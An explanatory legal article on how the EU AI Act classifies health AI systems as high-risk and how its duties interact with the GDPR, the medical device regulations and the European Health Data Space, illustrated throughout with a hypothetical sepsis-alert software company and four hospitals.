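# Health AI as a high-risk category under the EU AI Act, and its interaction with data-protection law

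## Which laws govern an AI system used in health care?

In the European Union, an AI system for health care usually falls under several laws at once. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence and places most AI-based medical devices in a "high-risk" category, with strict requirements on data, documentation and outside inspection. Two older regulations govern medical devices in general. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts what anyone may do with patients' records, and a newer law, the European Health Data Space (EHDS), sets up a permit system for research and other uses of those records. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act when it came into force on 27 July 2026. The European Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR and the device regulations, but neither is law yet.

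A hypothetical company develops software that reads a hospital's electronic records (temperature, heart rate, blood tests, medication) and warns ward staff when a patient is likely to be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The company trained the software's model on past patients' records from hospitals A and B in one member state and hospital C in another. It now sells the software to all three and to hospital D, whose records were not used in training.

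### What each law protects and whom it binds

The sepsis software counts as a medical device under *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), the Medical Device Regulation or MDR. The MDR defines a device by the purpose its manufacturer intends, and the definition covers software for the diagnosis, monitoring or prediction of disease. The IVDR (Regulation (EU) 2017/746) covers in vitro diagnostic devices, such as software that grades tumour cells on a tissue slide, which are used to test samples from the body. Both regulations require a device to do what its manufacturer claims without exposing patients to unacceptable risk. Most of the duties fall on the manufacturer, the company that sells the device under its own name.

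The AI Act aims to protect health, safety and the fundamental rights in the EU Charter, and to promote trustworthy AI (Article 1, as marked up in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The inclusion of rights matters for the sepsis software because a model could perform well on average and still miss sepsis more often in patients from one ethnic group, which raises a question of discrimination as well as performance. Non-binding guidance endorsed jointly by the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG, 2025), a body of member-state representatives, and the EU's AI Board gives a further reason for applying both the AI Act and the device regulations. The device regulations deal with the risks of medical software in general, but they do not explicitly address risks specific to AI.

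Most of the AI Act's duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, whether for money or free. A deployer uses the system under its own authority in a professional setting. The sepsis company is a provider, and the four hospitals are deployers. A provider outside the EU has the same duties once it sells in the EU.

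Much academic work falls outside the AI Act. Article 2, in Osborne Clarke's text, excludes systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also excludes research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, except testing in real-world conditions. A university group that rebuilds the sepsis model only to check whether the published results hold would have no duties under the AI Act, but the GDPR would still apply whenever it handled identifiable patients' records.

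The AI Act's requirements depend on what a system is for. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview distinguishes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, such as social scoring. High-risk uses are lawful if the system meets strict requirements; one of the Commission's examples is an AI application in robot-assisted surgery. Limited-risk systems must meet transparency rules, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot. The Act adds very little for the remaining systems. The sepsis software is high-risk because it is a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale.

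That outside body is a notified body, an independent organisation with official authority to check products against EU requirements. For this check, called a conformity assessment, the manufacturer compiles technical documentation on the device's design, data, risks and test results. The notified body examines the documentation and the manufacturer's quality management before it issues a certificate. Article 43(3) of the AI Act, whose amended wording appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts AI devices from a second, separate procedure. The manufacturer follows the procedure in device law, and the notified body checks the AI Act's requirements as part of it. According to MDCG, a single set of technical documentation serves both laws. The high-risk duties do not apply yet because the 2026 amendments postponed them.

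The GDPR, or *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), protects people when their personal data is processed. Personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and processing is almost anything done with it, including collecting, storing, consulting, sharing and deleting it. The controller decides why and how to process the data and has the main duties. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf and has fewer duties.

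The European Parliament's *European Health Data Space* summary separates the primary use of health records, which is care, from secondary uses such as research, innovation, policy-making and official statistics. Training the sepsis model is a secondary use because the patients' blood pressure was measured for their care. The EHDS regulation binds the organisations that hold records as well as those that want them. *Health data holders and the European Health Data Space (EHDS) regulation* (2025), from the Portuguese health ministry's shared-services body, SPMS, counts public and private healthcare providers among the "health data holders" and gives 26 March 2029 as the date the rules on secondary use begin to apply.

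### One organisation, several roles

Each law has its own terms, and they do not always correspond. MDCG treats the "manufacturer" in device law as the "provider" in the AI Act, so the sepsis company is both. However, a "user" in device law is the professional or layperson who uses the device, who may not be the "deployer" under the AI Act. Here, the nurse who reads the alert is the user, while the hospital is the deployer.

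Under the GDPR, an organisation's role can change with the task. When a company chooses to train a product on records from hospitals A, B and C, it decides the purpose and means of the processing, which makes it a controller. When it runs the finished software on hospital D's current patients, on D's instructions, it is D's processor. If it keeps some of D's records to improve the next version for its own purposes, it becomes a controller for that use.

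The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data-protection authorities, makes the same distinction in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). In one example, an agency analyses customer records for a retailer, and the Board treats the agency as a processor. In another, an independent research institute receives patient records from a hospital and is free to decide what to do with them. The institute is not acting for the hospital, and its position under the GDPR depends on its own circumstances.

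A hospital can also be both provider and deployer. Hospital A would be both if its own data scientists built a sepsis model and the hospital put it into service under its own name.

| | AI Act | MDR | GDPR | EHDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sepsis company | provider | manufacturer | controller when it trains the model, processor when it runs the software for a hospital | applicant for records |
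| Hospital D, which buys the software | deployer | employer of the users | controller | health data holder |
| Hospital A, had it built its own model | provider and deployer | maker of an in-house device | controller | health data holder |

### Health data, pseudonymised and anonymous

Health data are a special category of personal data under Article 9 of the GDPR, which prohibits processing them unless one of ten exceptions applies. The exceptions include the patient's explicit consent, diagnosis and treatment, certain public-health purposes (including the quality and safety of medical devices), and scientific research with a basis in EU or national law. Treating a patient for sepsis fits the exception for care. Training a commercial product on the same patient's record is much harder to justify under that exception, so the company has to look for another. Member states may also add their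 own conditions for health data, so the company could face different rules at hospital C than at hospitals A and B.

Before sharing patient records, hospitals usually replace the name and patient number with a code and store the key separately. These pseudonymised records remain personal data for anyone who can obtain the key or identify the patients in some other way. Recital 26, in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*, treats pseudonymised records as information on an identifiable person if additional information could link them to that person.

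The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, which do not relate to an identified or identifiable person. A monthly count of sepsis cases in a large hospital would normally qualify as anonymous. Individual records are more difficult to classify, because a 97-year-old with a rare blood disorder and a known admission date may be recognisable without a name. The EDPB warns that re-identification is generally more likely to succeed where each person has a separate record with many detailed variables. Sepsis models learn from data of roughly this kind. The Board also says that the same file may be personal data for the hospital that has the key and anonymous for a recipient with no realistic means of identifying anyone. Its guidelines are a consultation version from July 2026, so the details may change.

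### Three ways to check a clinical model

Reproduction means obtaining a study's results again from the same data and code. Suppose the company published a paper reporting that its model caught 80% of sepsis cases six hours before the doctors did. A university team reproducing this figure would need the same patients' records from hospitals A, B and C, the code that cleaned them, and the lists of patients used for training and testing. If hospital B and the company have since deleted B's extract, the team cannot fully repeat the study, even with permission.

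External validation tests the finished model on patients from places or periods that its makers did not use to build it. Hospital D could run the software in the background for six months, hiding the alerts from staff, and then compare the alerts with the patients who developed sepsis. It would need its own records and a working copy of the software, but not the training records. Even if a reproduction confirmed the 80% figure exactly, the figure could fall to 50% at hospital D, where nurses take temperatures less often.

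The AI Act's terms can be confusing because "validation data" are used to evaluate and tune a model during development, not for external validation. "Testing data" are closer to external validation, since they are used for an independent evaluation before the system goes on the market, but the definition does not require them to come from a different hospital.

An audit is an examination of a system, its data or its documents by someone other than its maker. The notified body conducts an audit when it reviews the sepsis company's file, as does a data-protection authority when it asks hospital C on what legal ground it released its records. The access an auditor needs depends on the question. Documents and logs may be enough to show whether the company followed its own procedures. To check whether the training data contained too few older women, an auditor would need the records themselves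 or at least reliable counts by age and sex.

### Where the requirements pull apart

The requirements for high-risk systems encourage providers to use ample data that outsiders can inspect. According to the MDCG, training, validation and testing data sets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Under its guidance, the data should represent characteristics such as age, sex, race, ethnicity and geographical location. Providers must also document their data well enough for others to assess them.

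Under Article 5 of the GDPR, controllers may collect personal data only for specified purposes and may not later use them in ways incompatible with those purposes. They must limit the data to what is necessary and keep them in identifiable form no longer than the purposes require. Passing records to another organisation is also processing and must satisfy the same principles, so each new recipient needs a justification. The representativeness requirement gives the sepsis company a reason to add a fourth hospital and record ethnicity, which is a special category of data, while data protection is a reason to drop variables, delete the extracts once they have served their purpose, and withhold them from third parties who want to check the work.

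The conflict is only partial, because what data is necessary depends on the purpose. If a model needs 200,000 records to work for small groups of patients, the company can argue that all of them are necessary. Subject to safeguards, Article 5 also treats scientific research as compatible with the hospital's original purpose for collecting the data, and permits longer storage for research. It is less clear whether developing a commercial product counts as research.

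The AI Act generally leaves data-protection law in force when such conflicts arise. Under Article 2(7), in the amended text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, EU data-protection law applies to personal data processed in connection with the Act's rights and obligations. Under the same paragraph, the Act "shall not affect Regulation (EU) 2016/679" (the GDPR), "[w]ithout prejudice to Articles 4a and 59". Article 4a allows the use of special categories of data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. Article 59 concerns the reuse of personal data in regulatory sandboxes, where developers build and test certain AI systems under an authority's supervision. Outside those two articles, a company that needs more representative records must have a basis in data-protection law for using them.

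## Which health AI systems are high-risk?

An AI system is high-risk under the AI Act if it meets the conditions of either Article 6(1) or Article 6(2). Article 6(1) covers AI in regulated products, including medical devices, and applies to most diagnostic software. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, such as sorting emergency calls and pricing health insurance, whether or not the software is a medical device. The requirements start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

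Software can be high-risk under the Act only if it is an AI system, meaning that it infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations. The sepsis software is an AI system because it uses a model trained on past records. A hospital program that adds up points for pulse, temperature and breathing rate, using rules that doctors wrote, would probably not be an AI system, although it could still be a medical device.

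Both routes depend on the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising, sales material and technical documentation. A company therefore cannot call a product a research tool in the manual while advertising it as a diagnostic aid.

Much of the detail on classification comes from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May 2026. The Commission took comments until 23 July, and no final version had appeared by early December. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) expected adoption by the end of 2026, but the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), found no formal timetable. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.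 The draft reflects the postponed dates but not the paragraphs that the July amendments added to Article 6.

### Medical devices under Article 6(1)

An AI system is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it meets two conditions. It must be a product covered by one of the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, which include the MDR and the IVDR, or a safety component of such a product. The product must also need a third-party conformity assessment, which for medical devices is done by a notified body.

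The law firm Timelex explains in *Navigating Compliance Considerations Under the AI Act for AI-Driven Medical Devices* that stand-alone software for diagnosis, treatment recommendations or patient monitoring is itself the product. For most clinical AI, high-risk status therefore depends on whether device law requires assessment by a notified body, which in turn depends on the device's risk class.

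The MDR has four classes, which in rising order of risk are I, IIa, IIb and III. Rule 11, in Annex VIII of the MDR, assigns software to them:

- Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is class IIa. It is class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration.
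- Software that monitors physiological processes is class IIa, or class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger.
- All other software is class I.

Every device in class IIa or above needs assessment by a notified body. Most diagnostic and decision-support software meets this second condition because hospitals buy it to help make decisions about patients. A program that suggests possible causes of a rash is at least class IIa, even if a dermatologist always makes the diagnosis. Little software remains in class I, though an app that predicts fertile days for a couple trying to conceive is one example. Tandem Health, a clinical AI vendor, cites an analysis in *npj Digital Medicine* that found about 75% of commercial AI-enabled medical devices are in radiology, nearly all of them in class IIa or above. The Commission has proposed changes to how software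 is classified, but Rule 11 remains in force.

The IVDR sorts devices into classes A to D, mainly by their purpose. Class A is mostly general laboratory equipment, and class B covers tests that no other rule covers. Class C includes tests for the screening, diagnosis or staging of cancer, and class D includes the screening of donated blood for HIV. Software that grades tumour cells on a tissue slide is in class C, so a notified body must assess it.

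The joint guidance from MDCG applies Article 6(1) to each class:

| Type of device | Notified body? | High-risk under Article 6(1)? |
|---|---|---|
| MDR class I | no | no |
| MDR class I, if sterile, measuring or a reusable surgical instrument | yes | yes |
| MDR class IIa, IIb or III | yes | yes |
| Products without a medical purpose in MDR Annex XVI, such as some cosmetic lasers | depends on the product | yes, if a notified body is needed |
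| IVDR class A | no | no |
| IVDR class A, if sterile | yes | yes |
| IVDR class B, C or D | yes | yes |
| Device that a hospital makes for itself under Article 5(5) of the MDR or IVDR | no | no |

The device class helps determine whether a system is high-risk, but the high-risk label does not raise the device's class. A device that falls outside Article 6(1) may still be covered by Annex III, which matters most for devices that hospitals make themselves.

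Lawyers do not all agree on whether class I software is high-risk. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) argues that a manufacturer of class I software cannot avoid the high-risk label by pointing out that it certifies the product itself. The argument relies on a European Commission passage about products such as toys and machinery. Manufacturers of some of these products may do without an outside assessor if they follow official technical standards, but the Commission still considers the products high-risk, reasoning that a manufacturer's choice of procedure should not change the classification. However, the maker of an ordinary class I device has no such choice, because the MDR does not require a notified body for that device under any procedure. MDCG's reading fits the wording of Article 6(1) better.

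### AI features inside a larger device

An AI feature built into a scanner or an infusion pump is often not a product in its own right. In that case, it is high-risk under Article 6(1) only if it is a safety component and a notified body must assess the whole device.

The 2026 amendments, in the text published by the Future of Life Institute, clarify what a safety component is. Under Article 3(14), a component qualifies if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety, or property. The amended definition adds that a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate such risks. Three new paragraphs in Article 6 then draw the boundaries:

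- Article 6(1a) excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control.
- Article 6(1b) brings back any system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety.
- Article 6(1c) concerns products that need a third-party assessment only because of other risks, such as radio interference that does not affect health. They do not meet the assessment condition.

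An infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient's vein. An AI feature that predicts when the ward should order more tubing is not a safety component, because it improves efficiency and its failure would lead to a late order. A feature that detects air in the line and stops the pump is a safety component, because its purpose is to prevent harm. Article 6(1b) applies to a feature that manages charging to make the battery last longer if a fault could cut the power during an infusion, even though the feature seems to be performance optimisation. The European Commission gives a similar example of an AI system that makes a household gas appliance more efficient, which is a safety component if a fault could lead to carbon monoxide, a fire or an explosion.

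Under the draft guidelines, the test is whether a failure "could" endanger people, while Article 6(1b) of the amended law uses "would". Manufacturers may argue that the law now requires a higher probability of harm. The difference may not matter much in practice, since the draft already requires more than a theoretical possibility of failure.

These changes do not help the sepsis company. Article 6(1a) only prevents certain systems from counting as safety components, but the sepsis software falls under Article 6(1) because it is itself the device, so calling the alerts "user assistance" for nurses would make no difference. Article 6(1c) does not help either, since the MDR requires a notified body because of risks to patients.

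### Health uses in Annex III

Annex III lists specific uses in eight areas. The list is exhaustive, so a system is not high-risk under Article 6(2) merely because it operates in a sensitive field such as health.

**Eligibility for health services.** Point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities, or organisations acting on their behalf, use to decide who is eligible for essential public benefits and services, including healthcare. The European Commission distinguishes between finding people who may need care and deciding who can have it. A system that checks whether women qualify for a mammogram before inviting them is high-risk, but one that only identifies people in need of preventive care is not, as long as nobody uses its output to prioritise or exclude them. The Commission also includes systems that allocate limited hours of home care or recommend which applications for healthcare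 an external body should examine in depth.

**Life and health insurance.** Point 5(c) refers to "risk assessment and pricing", but the European Commission considers either one enough. Point 5(c) includes private long-term care insurance, life insurance attached to a loan, and some personal pensions. It excludes claims handling, because the insurer is checking a claim against an existing policy. The line is somewhat arbitrary to a patient, since a refused claim for an operation can matter more than a higher premium. A system that decides whether to fund a treatment might still fall under point 5(a) if the insurer acts for a public authority.

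**Emergency calls and triage.** Point 5(d) covers systems that evaluate or classify emergency calls, systems that dispatch emergency services or set their priorities, and systems for emergency patient triage, which means deciding who needs care first. The European Commission interprets this as including a system that monitors queued calls and alerts staff to those that sound life-threatening, even though a person decides what to do. It also includes software that prioritises patients in an emergency department without making a clinical assessment. Point 5(d) does not cover software that only transcribes calls or software that estimates patients' healing times to help a hospital manage its beds.

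Triage software may also be a medical device, and it is unclear how the two routes fit together. Osborne Clarke believes that both apply. One sentence in the European Commission's draft supports this view, since it provides that triage devices meeting the conditions of Article 6(1) "shall also be classified as high-risk" under that provision. But the next sentence applies Article 6(2) to systems if Article 6(1) does not apply, which suggests that the product route takes priority. If both routes apply, the requirements for a triage device could start in December 2027 rather than August 2028.

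Point 1(b) of Annex III covers **biometric categorisation** systems, which use biometric data, such as a person's face or way of walking, to infer sensitive characteristics, including health, and sort people by them. The European Commission's example is a system that analyses how patients walk for early signs of disease and assigns them to categories such as "early" or "advanced". Osborne Clarke points out that the Commission also treats heartbeats, eye movements and recordings of electrical activity in the heart and brain as biometric data. On this reading, Annex III could cover many tools for tracking Parkinson's disease or detecting dementia, including some that hospitals make for themselves.

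**Emotion recognition.** Point 1(c) covers systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data. The European Commission says this includes a smartwatch that tracks its wearer's mood from voice and heart rate, even if only the wearer sees the results. Pain and fatigue are physical states rather than emotions, so a camera that looks for signs of pain in patients who cannot speak should be outside point 1(c). A companion chatbot that works only with text should also be outside it, but one that analyses the user's voice may be covered.

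### The exemption for minor tasks

Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that do not materially influence a decision. It does not apply to systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1), so the maker of a diagnostic device cannot use it. A system must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed categories.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
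- It detects patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, and does not replace or influence the completed assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task, such as indexing or translating documents before someone assesses them.

The provider decides, under the supervision of the authorities, whether its system is exempt from the high-risk category. According to the European Commission, software that summarises medical reports for an official deciding on healthcare benefits can be exempt if the official still reviews the relevant information in the reports. A chatbot that tells the official an applicant's age can be exempt, but one that answers legal questions about the applicant's case cannot, because its answers influence the decision. A system that displays casualties' locations and body temperatures at the scene of an accident can be exempt only if it does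 not evaluate that information to decide whom to treat first.

Having a person make the final decision therefore does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk category. Under Article 6(2), human involvement does not change what a system is for, and high-risk systems must have human oversight anyway. Human involvement matters for the exemption only if it helps to show that the system's own task is minor.

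An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions for exemption. The AI Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, and these can include their health. Suppose a council uses AI to sort applications for home care by predicted frailty before staff read them. Predicting frailty evaluates each applicant's health, so the system is not exempt, even though the provider might describe the sorting as preparation. Simply grouping applicants by age would not necessarily be profiling.

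Most health uses in Annex III involve evaluating someone's health or needs. In this field, the exemption is mainly useful for clerical tools.

### Where the research exclusions stop

Article 2(6) excludes AI systems made solely for scientific research, whatever kind of organisation makes them, so a company's laboratory can benefit too. If researchers at a university hospital build a model to study how sepsis develops, the model is excluded. If doctors there begin to treat patients on the basis of its alerts, it loses the exclusion because research is no longer its only purpose.

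Article 2(8) excludes work done before a system reaches the market, so the sepsis company can train several models on old records and compare them without first meeting the high-risk requirements. Once the company sells one of them, that system must comply, and the requirements also cover the data used to develop it. A company that didn't document its training data during the excluded period could find it hard to do so later.

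The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. A trial in which nurses at hospital C respond to a new model's alerts would be real-world testing, and device law has its own rules for clinical investigations. A silent trial, in which an unfinished model reads live records but nobody sees its alerts, is harder to classify. It cannot affect anyone's care, but it may well count as real-world testing because the definition depends on the setting rather than the effect on patients.

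Under Article 2(6), the Act does not apply to systems that exist solely for research, so they do not need to be classified. Osborne Clarke argues that, because classification depends on intended purpose, there is no research exception for systems that use biometric signals to monitor or group study participants. That is too broad for systems that exist solely for research, but it is more relevant to a drug company that develops such a system for a trial and also plans to sell it to clinics.

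### Seven systems classified

| System | High-risk? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis device | yes | A medical device in class IIb or III, so it needs a notified body |
| Chest X-ray reader | yes | A medical device in class IIa or above, so it needs a notified body |
| Sepsis model built by a hospital for its own wards | probably not | Device law requires no notified body, and ward monitoring is not an Annex III use |
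| Ambulance dispatch tool | yes | Annex III, point 5(d) |
| Health insurer's pricing model | yes | Annex III, point 5(c) |
| Appointment scheduler | no | No medical purpose and no Annex III use |
| General chatbot asked about symptoms | depends on how the provider presents it | A user's question does not by itself give the chatbot a medical purpose |

The sepsis device and the X-ray reader both provide information for decisions about diagnosis and treatment. A missed case of sepsis can be fatal, which points to class III. The company might argue that class IIb applies because nurses also watch the patient, but it would need a notified body in either class. The X-ray reader's class also depends on what could happen if it missed, for example, a tumour or a collapsed lung. An AI feature inside the X-ray machine that only warns of blurred images might count as quality control under Article 6(1a),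 if its failure would not endanger patients.

Whether a health AI system is high-risk can depend on the procedure that device law requires for it. Under Article 5(5) of the MDR, a hospital can make a device for its own patients without a notified body if, among other conditions, it has a suitable quality management system, explains why no equivalent device on the market would meet its patients' needs, and does not transfer the device to another legal entity. A hospital-built sepsis model could therefore fall outside the high-risk category even if it carries the same risk to patients as a high-risk model on the market.

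Hospital A would lose this advantage if it supplied its model to hospital D, a separate organisation, because the model would then need assessment by a notified body. The model could also become high-risk within hospital A if the emergency department used it to decide which waiting patients to see first, because that use would fall under point 5(d) of Annex III.

The dispatch tool is high-risk even if a dispatcher approves every ambulance. It rates how urgent each call is, so its task is neither purely procedural nor preparatory. The insurer's model is high-risk for similar reasons, even if the insurer sets prices by group. One of the European Commission's examples is a system that predicts a risk group's annual medical costs. The insurer then adds its expenses and profit to that prediction to set the premium.

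The European Commission lists appointment scheduling among the uses outside point 5(d), and this safely covers software that matches patients with free slots. If the software ranked patients by how ill they seemed, it could be a medical device. If a public authority used it to ration a scarce service, point 5(a) could apply, because the Commission includes prioritisation that materially affects access to essential services under that point.

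Chatbots are the hardest to classify. Whether software is a medical device depends on what its manufacturer intends it for, so a general assistant for writing and web searches does not become one when a user asks it about chest pain. But if the manufacturer advertised it as a way to find out what your symptoms mean, it would probably have a medical purpose. Rule 11 would then put it in class IIa or above, and it would be high-risk under Article 6(1).

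Annex III could make many general assistants high-risk if the European Commission's proposed interpretation is taken literally. Under that interpretation, if a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses, especially when they are feasible and foreseeable. For a general assistant, they could include sorting emergency messages or assessing applications for care. Excluding these uses in the terms of service is not enough if the company's marketing promotes them. General assistants would not all become medical devices, however, because Article 6(1) does not extend device law to products it does not already cover.

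The company that made an AI assistant may not be responsible for a high-risk use of it. If a hospital takes an assistant that is not high-risk and sets it up to decide how urgently people in a mental health crisis need help, the hospital changes the assistant's intended purpose and takes on the provider's obligations under Article 25. The European Commission considers a chatbot used this way high-risk even if it makes no diagnosis.

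## What does the high-risk label require, and where do those duties meet the GDPR?

Articles 9 to 15 and 17 of the AI Act contain most of a provider's obligations, and Article 26 contains most of a deployer's. None of them applies yet. Once they do, the sepsis company and its four hospitals must comply with the AI Act and the GDPR at the same time, often for the same records and alerts. Some of the work can satisfy both laws, but several duties that look alike are different. For patients, some of the rights in the AI Act do not extend to most medical devices.

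### The provider's duties

Apart from Article 10, on data, these are the provider's main duties in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the amended Act:

| Article | What the provider must do | Example for the sepsis software |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and repeat this throughout the system's life | Missed cases, or so many false alarms that nurses ignore the real ones |
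| 11, technical documentation | Show before sale how the system meets the requirements, and keep the file up to date | One file for the AI Act and the MDR |
| 12, logs | Build the system so that it can record relevant events automatically | The time of each alert, the score and the software version |
| 13, instructions | Tell deployers how accurate the system is, what affects its accuracy and how to interpret its output | A warning that accuracy falls if staff take temperatures only once a day |
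| 14, human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it | A nurse can dismiss an alert after examining the patient |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Achieve an appropriate level of each, and state the accuracy in the instructions | A visible error message when the laboratory results stop arriving |
| 17, quality management | Have written procedures for design, testing, data management, monitoring after sale and incident reports | A rule on who approves a retrained model |

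The Act sets no minimum accuracy. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level, and Article 9 requires the provider to test against measures and thresholds it defined beforehand. The sepsis company might decide that its software must catch at least 75% of cases, with no more than four false alarms for every true one. If the software then caught 68%, the company could not simply lower the target to pass. A notified body could also object that 75% was too low.

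Device manufacturers already have risk files and quality systems under the MDR. The AI Act lets them add the new material to those files instead of starting a second set, but some of the additions are substantial. Article 9 covers risks to fundamental rights as well as health, and Article 14 requires the company to consider automation bias, people's tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output.

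### What Article 10 means for the sepsis data

Article 10(3) requires data that is relevant, sufficiently representative, and as complete and free of errors as possible for the intended purpose. If the company sells its software for adults on general wards, intensive-care records are of limited relevance, because those patients are already very ill and staff measure their blood pressure almost continuously. If it advertises the software for all inpatients, it also needs intensive-care records and children's records.

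The company must also document how it chose and prepared the data. Article 10(2) covers the data's origin and original purpose, labelling and cleaning, and any gaps. It also covers assumptions about what the data measure, which matter for sepsis because no single test defines the condition. The company could label a patient as a sepsis case if the hospital entered a sepsis code at discharge, but this would miss cases that nobody recognised, and the model would learn to predict which patients receive the code rather than which patients develop sepsis. The company could instead look for a combination of blood cultures, antibiotics and failing organs. That would find some of the missed cases, but the labels would depend on how readily doctors at each hospital order blood cultures.

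Training and test data can be perfectly representative of the patient population and still include too few cases from a small group to show whether the software works for that group. Suppose the company has records of 200,000 admissions and 2% of the patients developed sepsis, which gives 4,000 cases. A minority ethnic group that makes up 3% of admissions, with the same rate of sepsis, contributes about 120 cases. If the company sets aside a fifth of the records for testing, the test data contain only about 24 cases from this group. If the software catches about 80% of them, the 95% margin of error is roughly plus or minus 16 percentage points, so the true rate could be as low as 64%. To reduce the margin to 5 points, the company would need about 246 of the group's cases in the test data.

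The Act does not specify how many cases are enough. It allows a provider to meet the requirements with a combination of data sets, so hospital C's records can make up for a shortage at A and B.

The Act does not demand perfect data, presumably because hospital records always contain errors and gaps, but some of these matter more than others. If nurses at hospital B enter temperatures at the end of a shift, the recorded times may be hours late, and a claim that the software gives six hours' warning depends on those times. Missing values can also be informative, because doctors tend to order a lactate test, which can reveal that tissues are short of oxygen, when they are already worried about a patient. Filling the gaps with average values may hide this pattern, but if the company leaves it in, the software may mostly detect that a doctor is worried.

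Providers must look for biases that could affect health and safety or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures against them. Pulse oximeters, which clip onto a finger to estimate blood oxygen, can read too high in patients with darker skin. A sepsis model that uses those readings could underestimate the danger to these patients, even if they are well represented in the data.

The Act singles out biases that arise when a system's outputs influence its later inputs. Suppose a sepsis alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early, and the patient never develops sepsis. If the company retrains the model on that record, the model may learn that the patient's original symptoms were harmless.

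Article 10(4) requires the data to take account of the setting in which people will use the system, as far as the intended purpose requires. Records from three hospitals in two countries may not be enough for a product sold throughout the EU. The company could add records from more hospitals or narrow the intended purpose to wards that take observations at least every four hours. Narrowing the purpose is cheaper, but hospital D might then be unable to use the software as instructed.

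### The hospital's duties

Under Article 26, hospital D must use the software according to the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A junior nurse who needs permission to call a doctor would be a poor choice. The hospital must also monitor how the software performs and keep the logs it controls, normally for at least six months.

If the hospital controls the input data, it must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. The company could therefore reasonably expect hospital D to take temperatures as often as the instructions require. If the hospital has reason to think that the software presents a risk even when used correctly, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use of the software. After a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately.

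Hospital D would not have to check the training data. It depends on the company's instructions, which Article 13 requires to include figures for specific patient groups only "when appropriate". A hospital that wanted figures for its own population could ask for them in the purchase contract or run an external validation itself.

### When the duties start

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) amends the AI Act to postpone the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for products. According to its recitals, the requirements were postponed because both the technical standards and the national authorities were late.

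A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement once the EU has published the reference to that standard. European standards bodies missed deadlines for these standards in April and August 2025. By 21 October 2026, when the European Parliament's research service updated its timeline of the Act, they had published one, on quality management. The others, including those on data, were still in development. The Commission must publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on combining the AI Act's procedures with those in product law. Device manufacturers would then have a year to use them, but providers of Annex III systems that are also devices might have only four months.

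Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system sold or put into service before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to recital 39 in the Official Journal of the European Union, this exemption covers a type and model of system, not just individual copies. If the sepsis company sells version 3 to hospital A in June 2028, it can sell the same version to hospital D in 2029 without meeting the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The MDR still applies to both sales.

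It is unclear how much the company could change. The recital allows sales to continue "as long as the design of that high-risk AI system remains unchanged", but then applies the full requirements if there is a "significant change". Retraining a model in a way that alters its accuracy would probably count as a significant change, while correcting a spelling mistake on the screen would not. Many updates fall between these two cases. The rule also gives companies a reason not to update old models, although clinical models often need updating as treatments and patients change.

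Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities have a shorter exemption and must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The Act does not define "public authority", so it is uncertain whether the term covers every public hospital.

The amended text also leaves open which date governs a device that is high-risk by both routes, such as medical software for emergency triage. Article 113 gives one date for systems classified under Article 6(2) and another for those classified under Article 6(1), with no rule for a system that belongs to both groups. Article 43(3) addresses these devices only by requiring the provider to follow the conformity assessment in device law. This arguably supports applying the later date too, since the assessment and the requirements belong together. But a triage device is literally within the group that starts in December 2027, and nothing in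 Article 113 excludes it. A cautious manufacturer would prepare for that earlier date.

### Rights that most medical devices escape

Some of the AI Act's duties towards individuals apply only to Annex III systems. Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people when such a system makes or helps make decisions about them. Article 27 requires certain deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before using such a system. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions. The sepsis device is high-risk only under Article 6(1), so none of the three applies to it.

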